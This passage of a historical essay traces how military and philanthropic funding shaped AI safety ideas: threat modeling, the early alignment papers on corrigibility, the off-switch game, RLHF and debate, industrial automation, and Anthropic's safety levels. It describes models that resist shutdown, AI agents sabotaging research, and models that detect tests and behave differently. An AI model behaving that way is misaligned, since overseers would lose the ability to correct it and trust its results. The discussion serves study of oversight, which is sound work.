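Company safety frameworks draw on several of these traditions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists safeguards against malicious users, the threat Anderson described, separately from safeguards against a misaligned model. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* refers to security levels that RAND published in 2024 for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. RAND ranked defenses by the attackers they could stop, from amateurs to the most capable states. This ranking resembles the Orange Book more than it resembles anything in content moderation, and RAND had also published the Ware report.

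AI control researchers plan for a model that may not cooperate with its developers, using terms borrowed from computer security such as "red team", "threat model" and "untrusted". Peters distrusted programs because of the people who might be using them, but in AI control the adversary can be the model itself, even when no hostile person is using it.

### Four answers

The military's influence on threat modeling is better documented than its influence on levels of autonomy or human oversight. The Pentagon stated a need, Ware's and Anderson's groups responded to it, and the Orange Book turned their work into rules that companies had to learn if they wanted to sell to the government. Ideas about attacks on machine learning mostly moved the other way, from universities and companies to DARPA.

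Classification labels and planning for a hostile state fit specifically military needs. The malicious user is a more general threat. Banks, for example, also face it from tellers who use their authorized access to steal.

Civilians were planning against imagined attackers long before computers existed. For decades the London lockmaker Bramah displayed a lock in its window and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it, and the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs did so in 1851. The strong claim that such planning depended on military patronage is therefore wrong about the general idea, and Szegedy's and Biggio's work shows that it is also wrong about adversarial machine learning. The claim is strongest for the security of shared computers, where no civilian program is known to have been both as early as the defense program and independent of it. Even there, criminals would probably have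 forced businesses to plan for attackers once their computers were on the internet.

Companies that don't depend on defense money still use the general parts of the defense work, though the labels have mostly disappeared. The weak form is better supported here than for the other two concepts, because commercial designers had dismissed deliberate attack as unrealistic, the Pentagon paid people to take it seriously, and the NSA kept the evaluation of secure systems away from a civilian agency.

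If military patronage has influenced AI safety, the influence may show in who counts as an adversary. A red team that gets a chatbot to give dangerous advice about self-harm records a successful attack, even though the person most likely to ask for such advice is in distress. A content moderator would be more likely to call that person a user. A study of companies' design decisions could test whether the word "adversary" has changed what they build for such people.

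## Who funded the founding papers of AI alignment

*Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue what people intend. Unlike research on AI control, most early alignment papers started from friendly comparisons, such as a pupil, an employee or an office cleaner. Six of the best-known came out between 2015 and 2018, when the field was small enough for a few papers to set its vocabulary, and only one of the six lists a defense funder.

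### Programmers, pupils and debaters

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked how to build a system that lets its programmers correct it. They assumed a machine that scores possible outcomes and picks the action with the highest expected score. Such a machine has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because it can usually score more by staying on. One remedy is to compensate the machine when someone presses the shutdown button, by giving it the score it would have expected if nobody had.

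This fails because the machine can raise its expected score by arranging for the button to be pressed. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the compensation rises to 10. The machine now scores 10 whichever way the coin lands, so it builds the arm.

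Soares and colleagues described a programmer who wants to fix a bug, and they used expected utility theory, which comes from economics and philosophy. They also argued against holding a hostile machine in check. If a toaster burns the bread, they wrote, the next step is not to add a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. They wanted a machine with no incentive to resist, whereas Anderson's Air Force panel had assumed an attacker and designed a barrier.

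In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at Berkeley (2016) described a human teacher and a robot learner. The human knows what she wants and the robot doesn't, but both do well only if she gets it. In their example, she makes two items, each either a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to her and a paperclip 0.49. Two staples are worth slightly more than one of each (1.02 against 1.00), but the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.02 but gets a mixed batch worth 50. A good teacher therefore sometimes acts differently than she would alone. The model comes from game theory, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare it to economists' work on how employers get employees to act in their interest.

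The same four researchers soon applied this model to shutdown. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the robot can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human's decision. Suppose it thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40% chance of costing her 10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6, if she knows which case it is and blocks the bad one. The robot's incentive to leave the switch alone is the gap between waiting and its next best option:

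$$\Delta = \min\{\,E[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\; E[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\,\}$$

Here $U$ is what the action is worth to the supervisor, and $\Delta$ is the smaller of 6 and 4. A robot that is certain of $U$ gains nothing by waiting, and one that thinks its supervisor is a poor judge may do better to ignore her. For example, a car driving a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. The human in this game resembles a company and the robot an employee, a comparison from the economics of contracts.

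In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues imagined an office-cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because that is quicker, or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it. Users can't spend hours inspecting every job, so designers have to make the most of a limited "oversight budget". The example draws on machine learning and accident prevention, and they treated malicious attackers as a separate topic. They did discuss one technique that looks like a chain of command, in which a program gives broad tasks to sub-agents that delegate in turn. For this they cited a 1993 paper called "Feudal reinforcement learning". Their list of problems was still used widely enough in 2024 to prompt a critical re-examination, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*.

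In Christiano, Leike and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a "human overseer" watches two clips of a machine's behavior, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A program learns to predict these choices, and the machine trains on the predictions. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total rewards that the program assigns to the clips, the predicted chance that the overseer prefers the first is

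$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

so a lead of one point means about 73%. The formula comes from statistics and the psychology of choice, and chess ratings work in a similar way. With 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips. For most of the standard tasks the overseers were contractors, and the researchers estimated that five hours of such work at the US minimum wage would cost about $36. This overseer gives no orders and has no stop button, and is more like a taste tester than an officer. Companies later used versions of the method to train chatbots, which probably makes it the most influential of the six.

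In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue before a human judge. In their example, one recommends a vacation in Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The judge has to follow only this one line of argument. The method depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they called an empirical question. They took the structure from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how hard they are to solve or check, and from programs that learn Go by playing themselves. A novice who can't judge a master's moves can still see who won the game. Debate is the most adversarial method in the six papers, although the opponent's purpose is to protect the judge.

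### The acknowledgments

| Paper | Defense | Civilian government | Philanthropy and nonprofits | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Corrigibility* | None named | None named | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | None named |
| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | DARPA's SIMPLEX program and a Defense Sciences Office contract | NSF fellowship | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Future of Life Institute | Berkeley Deep Drive |
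| *The Off-Switch Game* | None named | NSF career award and NSF fellowship | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Open Philanthropy, Future of Life Institute | Berkeley Deep Drive |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | None named | None named | Future of Life Institute grant to Christiano | Thanks to Google Brain; Christiano did some of his work at OpenAI |
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* | None named | None named | None named | No grant, but thanks to OpenAI and DeepMind for their support |
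| *AI safety via debate* | No funding statement | No funding statement | No funding statement | No funding statement; all three researchers worked at OpenAI |

None of the six papers names the Office of Naval Research. Some of their funding is hard to assign to a single column. OpenAI was legally a nonprofit until 2019, when it added a for-profit arm, so the last two papers could partly count as philanthropy. Berkeley Deep Drive is a university center that carmakers and technology companies sponsor. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, also at Berkeley, started in 2016 with about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy. Christiano worked on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* partly as a contractor for Theiss Research, a nonprofit that administers other funders' grants, and the acknowledgment doesn't show whose money that was.

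MIRI's funding came mostly from private donations. One of its largest donors in those years was the foundation of Peter Thiel, who co-founded Palantir, a military and intelligence contractor. This shows that a civilian gift can come from a fortune made partly through military work, but it doesn't justify inferring a military view of shutdown buttons.

### What DARPA paid for

The acknowledgment in the February 2024 revision of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists both SIMPLEX and contract N66001-15-2-4048. The Defense Sciences Office ran SIMPLEX, so the two entries may describe the same award.

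SIMPLEX stood for Simplifying Complexity in Scientific Discovery. DARPA's *New Mathematical Tools Seen as Key to Maximizing Value of Scientific Data* (2014) asked for ways to combine data from different sciences, which might help people discover new materials or drugs. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, listed "autonomous platforms" among the areas of interest, alongside neuroscience and climate science, which gave a robotics group an obvious basis for applying. But DARPA did not ask how a machine should learn what its user wants. The Navy had a need that explained its interest in the thermocline, but no similar need connects SIMPLEX to a lesson about staples.

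The contract number is weak evidence of a direct link between supervisory control and alignment. Its prefix, N66001, belongs to the Navy's research center in San Diego, whose predecessor worked with Sheridan on undersea vehicles. But the center handles contracts for many DARPA projects, including ones that have nothing to do with the sea.

*The Off-Switch Game* is a useful comparison because the same four people wrote it within months of the earlier paper, and it lists no defense grant. Its robot still defers to a human whose wishes it has to learn, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the game as a case of their earlier model. DARPA funding therefore made no visible difference to how they pictured the relationship between human and robot. But this is only one pair of papers, and an idea that DARPA had encouraged could have carried over into the second even if DARPA didn't fund it.

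Other sponsors have since paid for work on the same game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) grew out of a MIRI-affiliated workshop and received some support from the Australian Research Council. It extends the analysis to people whose mistakes follow almost any pattern. *The Oversight Game* (2025) covers longer tasks, in which an AI system decides at each step whether to act or ask. But according to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), researchers have made little progress in defining goals that are both useful and corrigible since Soares and colleagues set out the requirements.

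Six famous papers are also a small and unrepresentative sample. A list of papers from the same years on attacks against neural networks would probably include more defense-funded work.

### Debts that no acknowledgment records

A funding statement lists who paid for a particular piece of work, but not who trained the researchers or paid for the mathematics they used. Pieter Abbeel, who worked on both Berkeley papers, had held early-career awards from the Air Force, the Navy and DARPA. Jacob Steinhardt, who worked on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had a graduate fellowship from the Hertz Foundation, which had also supported Philip Agre. Agre's case shows that such a fellowship is weak evidence of its holder's views.

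Military funding played a larger part in reinforcement learning. Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, its mathematical basis, at Air Force-funded RAND in the 1950s. The Air Force also funded much of the work at the University of Massachusetts from which Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton built the modern field. Four of the six papers rely heavily on their methods. This supports the weak form of the claim about military patronage, since without defense money the idea of a machine as something that maximizes a reward over time would have been much less available to researchers.

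This does little to support the strong form of the claim. Bellman's equations describe how a machine can get the highest score over many steps, but include no supervisor or enemy. Alignment researchers added a person because they worried that the score might be wrong. The formula for comparing clips also has a clear civilian origin. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published essentially the same model in 1929 to rank chess players.

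### Who has paid since 2015

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, made the first large round of AI safety grants in 2015, giving about $7 million to 37 projects. Most of the money came from a $10 million donation by Elon Musk. Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, added $1.2 million and soon became the field's largest philanthropic funder. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In early 2025 it offered $40 million for technical safety research in a single call for proposals, and that November it changed its name to Coefficient Giving.

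Companies probably spend more on alignment than any of these funders, but they do most of the work in-house and don't publish comparable figures. OpenAI did offer outside researchers $10 million in grants in late 2023.

Government money came later. In 2023 the NSF awarded $10.9 million for research on safe AI systems, with Open Philanthropy covering part of the cost. Britain has committed more. Its AI Security Institute started in 2023 as a task force with £100 million, and its Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers, had grown from £15 million to £27 million by February 2026. The project's partners include OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic, so AI companies are helping a government pay for research on their own products.

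The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British public body, set aside £59 million for a program on mathematical guarantees of AI safety. The British government modeled ARIA on ARPA and gave its program managers similar freedom, but left out the military mission. ARIA could still reproduce ARPA's influence on AI if that influence came mainly from ARPA's style of management.

Debate moved between sponsors as Irving changed employers. He took the idea from OpenAI to Google DeepMind, where *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presented ways for an honest debater to win with a feasible amount of computation. He then moved to the British institute, where *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) set out what developers would have to show before they could trust an AI research agent trained through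 debate. The danger it considers is that the agent, like a spy, sabotages a company's research, for example by producing false results. The institute had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name three months earlier, but that may not explain the focus on sabotage by AI systems, which researchers at companies and nonprofits were already studying.

### Philanthropists as patrons

Sociological research on AI safety has paid more attention to philanthropists than to the Pentagon. In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", a study of how the field produces and spreads its ideas. They argued that people interested in threats to human survival and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, had merged into one community. This community recruits through online forums and career advice, and produces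 knowledge through forecasts, research and prize competitions. Its members also work in companies, universities and government.

In such a community, the people who fund, conduct and judge research may know each other well. When Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that Amodei and Christiano were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as its executive director. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for disclosing this, but a program officer at ONR would rarely have been so close to a grantee.

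The questions asked of the Pentagon therefore apply to philanthropy too, and on the first of them philanthropy does better than DARPA. The foundations said they wanted research on keeping advanced AI under human control, paid for it, and got it. But MIRI announced *Corrigibility* in October 2014 (*New paper*), before the Future of Life Institute's first grants and about two years before Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI. Alan Turing had talked about "turning off the power at strategic moments" in a BBC lecture in 1951. As with the Pentagon and human engineering, the money seems to have spread an idea that already existed. Ahmed and her colleagues explain well how that spread happens, but a study of a community's habits can't show what its members would have believed with a different funder.

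### Are security agencies taking over?

Security agencies have gained a larger role in testing AI models. When the British AI Safety Institute dropped "Safety" from its name in February 2025, it announced a joint team with the Home Office on criminal misuse and closer work with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. In the United States, a task force set up in November 2024 to test AI for national security included the Defense Department and the nuclear weapons laboratories. The American AI Safety Institute also dropped "Safety" from its name in 2025 and now concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

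Most of this is about what a hostile person could do with a model, and much less is about whether the model's goals are the ones its developers intended. Both institutes also belong to civilian departments. There is little sign so far that security agencies are becoming major funders of alignment research, though published budgets rarely separate it from other work on AI security. They could afford to fund it, since a tenth of what US defense agencies spent on AI research in fiscal 2024 would be about $68 million, more than Open Philanthropy's 2025 call and the NSF's 2023 awards combined.

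## Oversight ideas from civilian industry and from countries with other funders

If defense funding led computer researchers to think in terms of graded delegation, watchful supervisors and adversaries, people with other funders should have thought differently. Chemical plants, power stations and foreign research councils also had to deal with machines that act for people. Comparing them with American AI laboratories is only a rough test, because most of these organizations had some military connections.

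### Operators in civilian control rooms

In an automated chemical plant around 1980, a computer kept temperatures and pressures steady while an operator watched the instruments. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, thought this arrangement gave people the jobs they do worst. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she wrote that designers automate because they consider operators unreliable, but they can only automate the tasks they know how to. The operator gets the rest, usually watching for faults and then either taking over or calling someone more experienced.

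Taking over from the computer requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Someone who has watched a computer run the plant for years may be a beginner again, and will have to take over when the plant is behaving strangely. They also won't have a feel for what the plant has been doing. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but an emergency leaves no time for this.

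Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited experiments by Norman Mackworth in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than people, checking those decisions in real time is what Bainbridge called "an impossible task" for the operator.

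Her remedies included practice on simulators and a short period of manual control in each shift. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault also hides it. If a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. AI developers face a similar choice when they decide whether a model should reason in language that people can read.

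The process industries therefore had human-on-the-loop oversight and a small hierarchy, even though they faced no enemy. But some of the research behind Bainbridge's paper was military. She cited seven chapters from a book based on a 1980 NATO symposium, though NATO's science program also supported much civilian work. Mackworth ran his experiments for the Royal Air Force during the Second World War, because radar operators on submarine patrols were missing signals. That military need produced some of the best evidence against relying on a supervisor to stay alert.

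The nuclear industry had already seen an accident of the kind Bainbridge described. In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a power station in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve should have closed, so the operators thought it had. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. Emergency pumps started automatically, as they should have, but the operators overrode them and cut the flow because a misleading instrument made them think the system had too much water. About half the reactor's core melted.

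American regulators responded by strengthening human supervision. They made power companies review their control rooms, add a display that summarized the reactor's condition, and put an engineer on each shift to advise the operators.

The civilian nuclear industry, however, had military ties. The Navy had developed this type of reactor for submarines, and all four operators on duty when the accident began had served in the Navy's nuclear program. Their training may have contributed to the mistake, since it had taught them to avoid filling the system completely with water. Two years before the accident, specialists from Lockheed, a missile manufacturer, had reviewed several nuclear control rooms for the power companies and found serious design problems. After the accident, the companies founded a safety institute, whose first head was a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine.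 This fits the weak form of the claim well, because military experience made certain ideas about operators more available to a civilian industry.

Older industries provide cleaner evidence of civilian origins. In 1924 the Japanese inventor Sakichi Toyoda completed an automatic loom that stopped by itself when a thread broke, so one worker could look after dozens of looms. This is a civilian origin for the "human on the loop", decades before the Air Force used the phrase. However, the worker's job was to fix stopped looms, not to judge whether a running one was doing the wrong thing.

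Remote supervision through a hierarchy is older still. In the 1850s Daniel McCallum, who managed the Erie Railroad, drew a chart of who reported to whom and used hourly telegraph reports to keep track of trains. The railroads had some military influence too, since Army engineers had surveyed and managed several early American lines.

Civilian engineers also tend to treat people as unreliable components. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticizes human factors specialists for seeing variation in human performance as something to eliminate or control, when few of their solutions would work without it. If the criticism is fair, the habit Edwards traced to SAGE is common well beyond air defense.

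### Wiener's refusal and Good's docile machine

Two mathematicians with military pasts gave early warnings about losing control of machines. One, Norbert Wiener, had worked during the war on predicting the paths of aircraft and later became a public critic of military research. When a researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked for a copy of one of his wartime papers, Wiener refused. The *Atlantic Monthly* published his reply, *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947), in January 1947. He argued that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that providing scientific information is not necessarily innocent, and that the only practical use of guided missiles was to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. He did not expect to publish anything more that could do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

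The refusal was mostly symbolic, since the paper belonged to the government and Wiener told the researcher to ask for it there. But that month he also canceled his own talk at a symposium on calculating machines because the military was funding it, according to Strand in *The 'Rebellious Scientist' Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut*.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) explained how a machine could do harm without any enemy being involved. He wrote that people wrongly assumed nothing could come out of a machine that they hadn't put into it, and that they could therefore always step in and change what it was doing. His counterexample was a checkers program that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of learning.

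Wiener worried that a machine could both act too fast for people to oversee and have a badly chosen purpose. A machine may finish its task before anyone understands what it is doing, so having a way to stop it isn't enough. He compared this to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles may work well but who can't stand up because he gets no signals from them about his body's position. As for purpose, a factory that a computer runs for maximum production could bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from war games could win on points at the cost of national survival. If we can't interfere once the machine has started, he wrote, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

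Wiener's examples come from both civilian and military life, and in each the person who needs protection from the machine is its owner. He compared the relationship to slavery, in which the master wants a slave who is both intelligent and subservient, and he thought complete intelligence and complete subservience were incompatible. The 1960 article does have some military influence, since his idea of people as parts of feedback systems came partly from his work on anti-aircraft guns.

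The article has a documented link to alignment research. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, opens with Wiener's sentence about purposes. Of the six early alignment papers, this is the only one that lists a defense grant, and its statement of the problem comes from a man who had publicly refused to help the military.

I.J. Good, a British statistician, was much closer to the military than Wiener. His CV, from Virginia Tech (2004), lists wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park, 11 years at Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency), three at the Admiralty Research Laboratory, and two as a consultant to the Institute for Defense Analyses in the United States, in a division that did research for the NSA. Between 1941 and 1964 he spent only three years in an ordinary university job. In the early 1950s, according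 to the University of St Andrews, he called his GCHQ work pointless but harmless.

Good is famous for a 1965 paper on the "ultraintelligent machine", which could surpass any person at every intellectual activity, including designing better machines. He argued that such a machine would set off an "intelligence explosion", and that the first one would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

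Good wrote the paper while he worked for the defense institute, but he had already described the explosion in a lecture at IBM. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good 1959) said that people might end up in a utopia or extinct, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". A note in the later paper, transcribed in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, dates the first draft to April 1963 and thanks a member of the institute's staff for typing it, which is the only help the institute is known to have given.

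In these passages, Good hoped the machine itself would explain how to control it, which would work only if it was already on our side. He did not imagine a machine that deceives its owners or propose a guard, though one might expect either from a codebreaker.

Wilks (2019) writes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* that Alan Turing, who led Good's group at Bletchley for a time, followed his 1951 remark about turning off the power by saying that people would still feel "greatly humbled".

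All three men had done war work, but so had a large share of British and American mathematicians of their generation, so their war work is weak evidence that war gave them the idea. The worry is also much older. Wiener credited Samuel Butler with an early prediction that machines might come to dominate humanity. Butler published it in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, when he was running a sheep farm.

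### Edinburgh, Tokyo and Toronto

Britain's main funder of university science in the early 1970s was a civilian body, the Science Research Council. In 1971 its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to assess AI research. Lighthill spent 39 days on the assessment. The council published his survey, with replies from four other scientists, in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He approved of industrial automation and of using computers to study the brain. He was far more dismissive of work meant to connect the two, such as building general-purpose robots (Royal Society, *Brain boxes*, 2025).

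The Lighthill report's main target was Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI center in Britain. Haigh writes in *Communications of the ACM* that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing the laboratory's funding. Haigh relies on the historian Jon Agar, whose own account is milder. Agar (2020) writes in *What is science for?* that the council gave the supposedly independent report a "preliminary steer", but that Lighthill also acted on his lifelong principle that the best research stays close to practical problems.

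This principle is much like the one George Heilmeier applied at DARPA two years later, when he demanded milestones from AI researchers. A civilian council and a military agency both lost patience with open-ended AI research at about the same time, so pressure to be useful evidently doesn't require a military patron. However, Lighthill had spent five years as director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment, which developed military aircraft technology.

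Critics and defenders of the report argued about whether the research was worth its cost and said little about who would supervise the machines. Michie took up that question in 1983, when he and Danny Kopec wrote a report for the European Commission on the dangers of computers whose reasoning doesn't match the way their operators think. Their report is close to what DARPA asked for in its 2016 call on explainable AI, but it came 33 years earlier and had a civilian sponsor.

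Edinburgh did have contact with the Pentagon, however. In 1972 Michie's department attended a meeting on Loch Tay with another Edinburgh department, a Soviet mathematics institute and four American organizations, including ARPA. The one piece of "bridging" work that Lighthill praised highly was Terry Winograd's program that followed English instructions to move blocks around, and it came from MIT's ARPA-funded laboratory.

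Japan had a civilian patron with more money, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry. In 1982 the ministry started the Fifth Generation project to build computers that reason with large stores of knowledge, and it spent roughly $400 million on the project over a decade. The planners hoped for machines that could translate, answer questions and advise people, and they cited an aging population and unproductive industries. Like Strategic Computing in the United States, the project fell well short of its goals.

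The two programs shared much of their technology, including expert systems and natural language, and differed more in their customers. A Japanese office worker and an American fighter pilot were both to get advice from a computer and decide what to do with it. The Fifth Generation project had no equivalent of DARPA's land vehicle, but the ministry started a separate project in 1983 on robots for nuclear plants, undersea work and disasters. The robots' operators would supervise from a distance, as Sheridan's did.

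Ideas traveled in both directions here as well. The Japanese project based its software on logic programming, which researchers in Marseille and Edinburgh had developed. DARPA cited the project to argue for funding Strategic Computing.

Geoffrey Hinton left Carnegie Mellon for the University of Toronto in 1987, partly to avoid military money. He has said that he disliked the Reagan administration's foreign policy and didn't want to depend on the Defense Department. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which has both public and private funding, also offered him time for basic research. In 2004, when few others in AI were interested in neural networks, the institute began to support a small program on them that he led. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio belonged to it, and the three later shared a Turing Award for deep learning.

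Canadian money therefore kept neural networks alive as a topic when they might have had a much harder time elsewhere. Under the weak form of the claim, the Pentagon did the same for other ideas. But Hinton brought the central ideas with him to Canada. His best-known paper on training neural networks, written with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams in 1986, acknowledged ONR and the System Development Foundation. The foundation's money came from the sale of the System Development Corporation, which wrote much of the software for SAGE. The National Research Council notes that RAND had spun off the corporation in 1957.

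For a long time, Canadian researchers wrote little about oversight. A network that recognizes handwriting needs training data and a test of its accuracy, and nobody has to command it. Hinton took an unusual view in 2025, when he argued that people won't be able to keep more intelligent machines submissive and should try to give them something like maternal instincts. His example of a less intelligent being that controls a more intelligent one was a baby with its mother. This is very different from command and control, but he said it nearly four decades after he left the United States, and he spent ten of those years partly at Google.

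In all three countries, civilian funders influenced the choice of topics more clearly than they influenced ideas about control. Perhaps anyone who builds such machines ends up with similar ideas, or perhaps American ideas had already spread. The second explanation can't be ruled out because the laboratories were in contact with each other. Butler's article and Toyoda's loom are therefore better evidence against the strong form of the claim than anything from Edinburgh, Tokyo or Toronto.

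### Anthropic's safety levels and Fort Detrick

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs), introduced in a policy published in September 2023, have a mixed history that is easier to trace. The policy sorts AI models by how dangerous they could be and requires stronger safeguards at higher levels. In May 2025 the company applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would give significant help to someone making a biological or chemical weapon.

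Anthropic said it had modeled the levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which tell laboratories how to handle dangerous organisms. These range from level 1, for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, to level 4, for agents such as Ebola virus, which researchers handle in sealed cabinets or while wearing suits with their own air supply.

Two civilian health agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and the National Institutes of Health, set out the current four biosafety levels in 1984. Much of the knowledge behind them came from Fort Detrick in Maryland, where the Army began developing biological weapons in 1943. Workers there kept catching the diseases they studied. Arnold Wedum, the physician in charge of safety, and his colleagues found that ordinary steps such as using a syringe or blender could release infectious droplets into the air. Detrick's engineers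 also developed airtight cabinets for handling the organisms.

In 1955, safety staff from the Army's biological warfare sites began holding regular conferences, which universities and health agencies later joined. The health agencies did more of the work of grading hazards and precautions. The Centers for Disease Control sorted organisms into four classes by hazard, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health set four levels of physical containment for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms.

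The path from the Army to the biosafety levels is documented, and Anthropic itself described the last step, from those levels to AI. Biosafety standards also outlasted their original sponsor's purpose, spreading widely after President Nixon ended the offensive weapons program in 1969. The case that containment met a specifically military need is much weaker. Weapons laboratories had an unusually severe safety problem because they grew dangerous organisms in quantity and turned them into aerosols, but hospitals and universities needed containment too. Around 1950, two civilian researchers, Edward Sulkin and Robert Pike, surveyed about 5,000 American laboratories and learned of more than 1,300 infections among their workers.

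The Army's work probably made good containment available sooner, which supports the weak form. But little that is recognizably military reached the ASLs this way. Biosafety levels mainly address accidents, because a virus does not plan to escape. The ASL-3 safeguards against people who might steal or misuse a model have more in common with computer security, where planning for a hostile person was already routine.

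The comparison with biology also leaves out the difficulty of determining which level an AI model needs. A microbiologist usually knows which organism is in the tube and can look up how to handle it. An AI company has to test a new model, and the result may be wrong if the model detects the test and behaves differently.

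## Disputes between military customers and AI companies over human control

Military buyers and AI companies have little reason to write down their assumptions about human control until a disagreement leads them to publish statements and go to court. The two best-known disputes are Google's over drone footage in 2018 and Anthropic's with the Pentagon in 2026, and only the second was mainly about human control.

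### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon program to analyze drone video with AI. Google's software was to detect and track vehicles and other objects and give the results to the Defense Department, according to an employee letter that IT-Online (2018) printed. About 4,000 employees signed the letter. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that a dozen people resigned and more than 1,000 academics signed a second petition.

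Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had assured employees that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" or launch weapons. The employees replied that once the military had the software, it could easily use it to help with those tasks. Their main demand was for Google to leave "the business of war" altogether, so requiring a human to approve each strike would not have satisfied them.

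In June 2018 Google told employees that it would not seek to renew the contract when it expired the following year. It then published AI principles in which it promised not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violated international norms, but said it would continue military work in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. In a separate section, Google promised "appropriate human direction and control" for all of its AI, including non-military products. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 also uses the word "appropriate", but the word is too common to show that Google borrowed it.

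Google revised the principles in February 2025. Its announcement, *Responsible AI*, cited a global competition for AI leadership and said the company would weigh whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks. It didn't mention that the promises about weapons and surveillance were gone, which Fortune (2025) reported. While relaxing its rules on military sales, Google used the same announcement to introduce safety measures against an AI system that deliberately undermines human control.

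### The 2025 contracts

OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024, and Anthropic formed a partnership with Palantir to supply US defense and intelligence agencies, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to develop AI agents for a variety of missions. The office said the contracts would also help the companies understand national security needs (CDAO, 2025).

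### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic's terms barred the use of its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept the language, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion.

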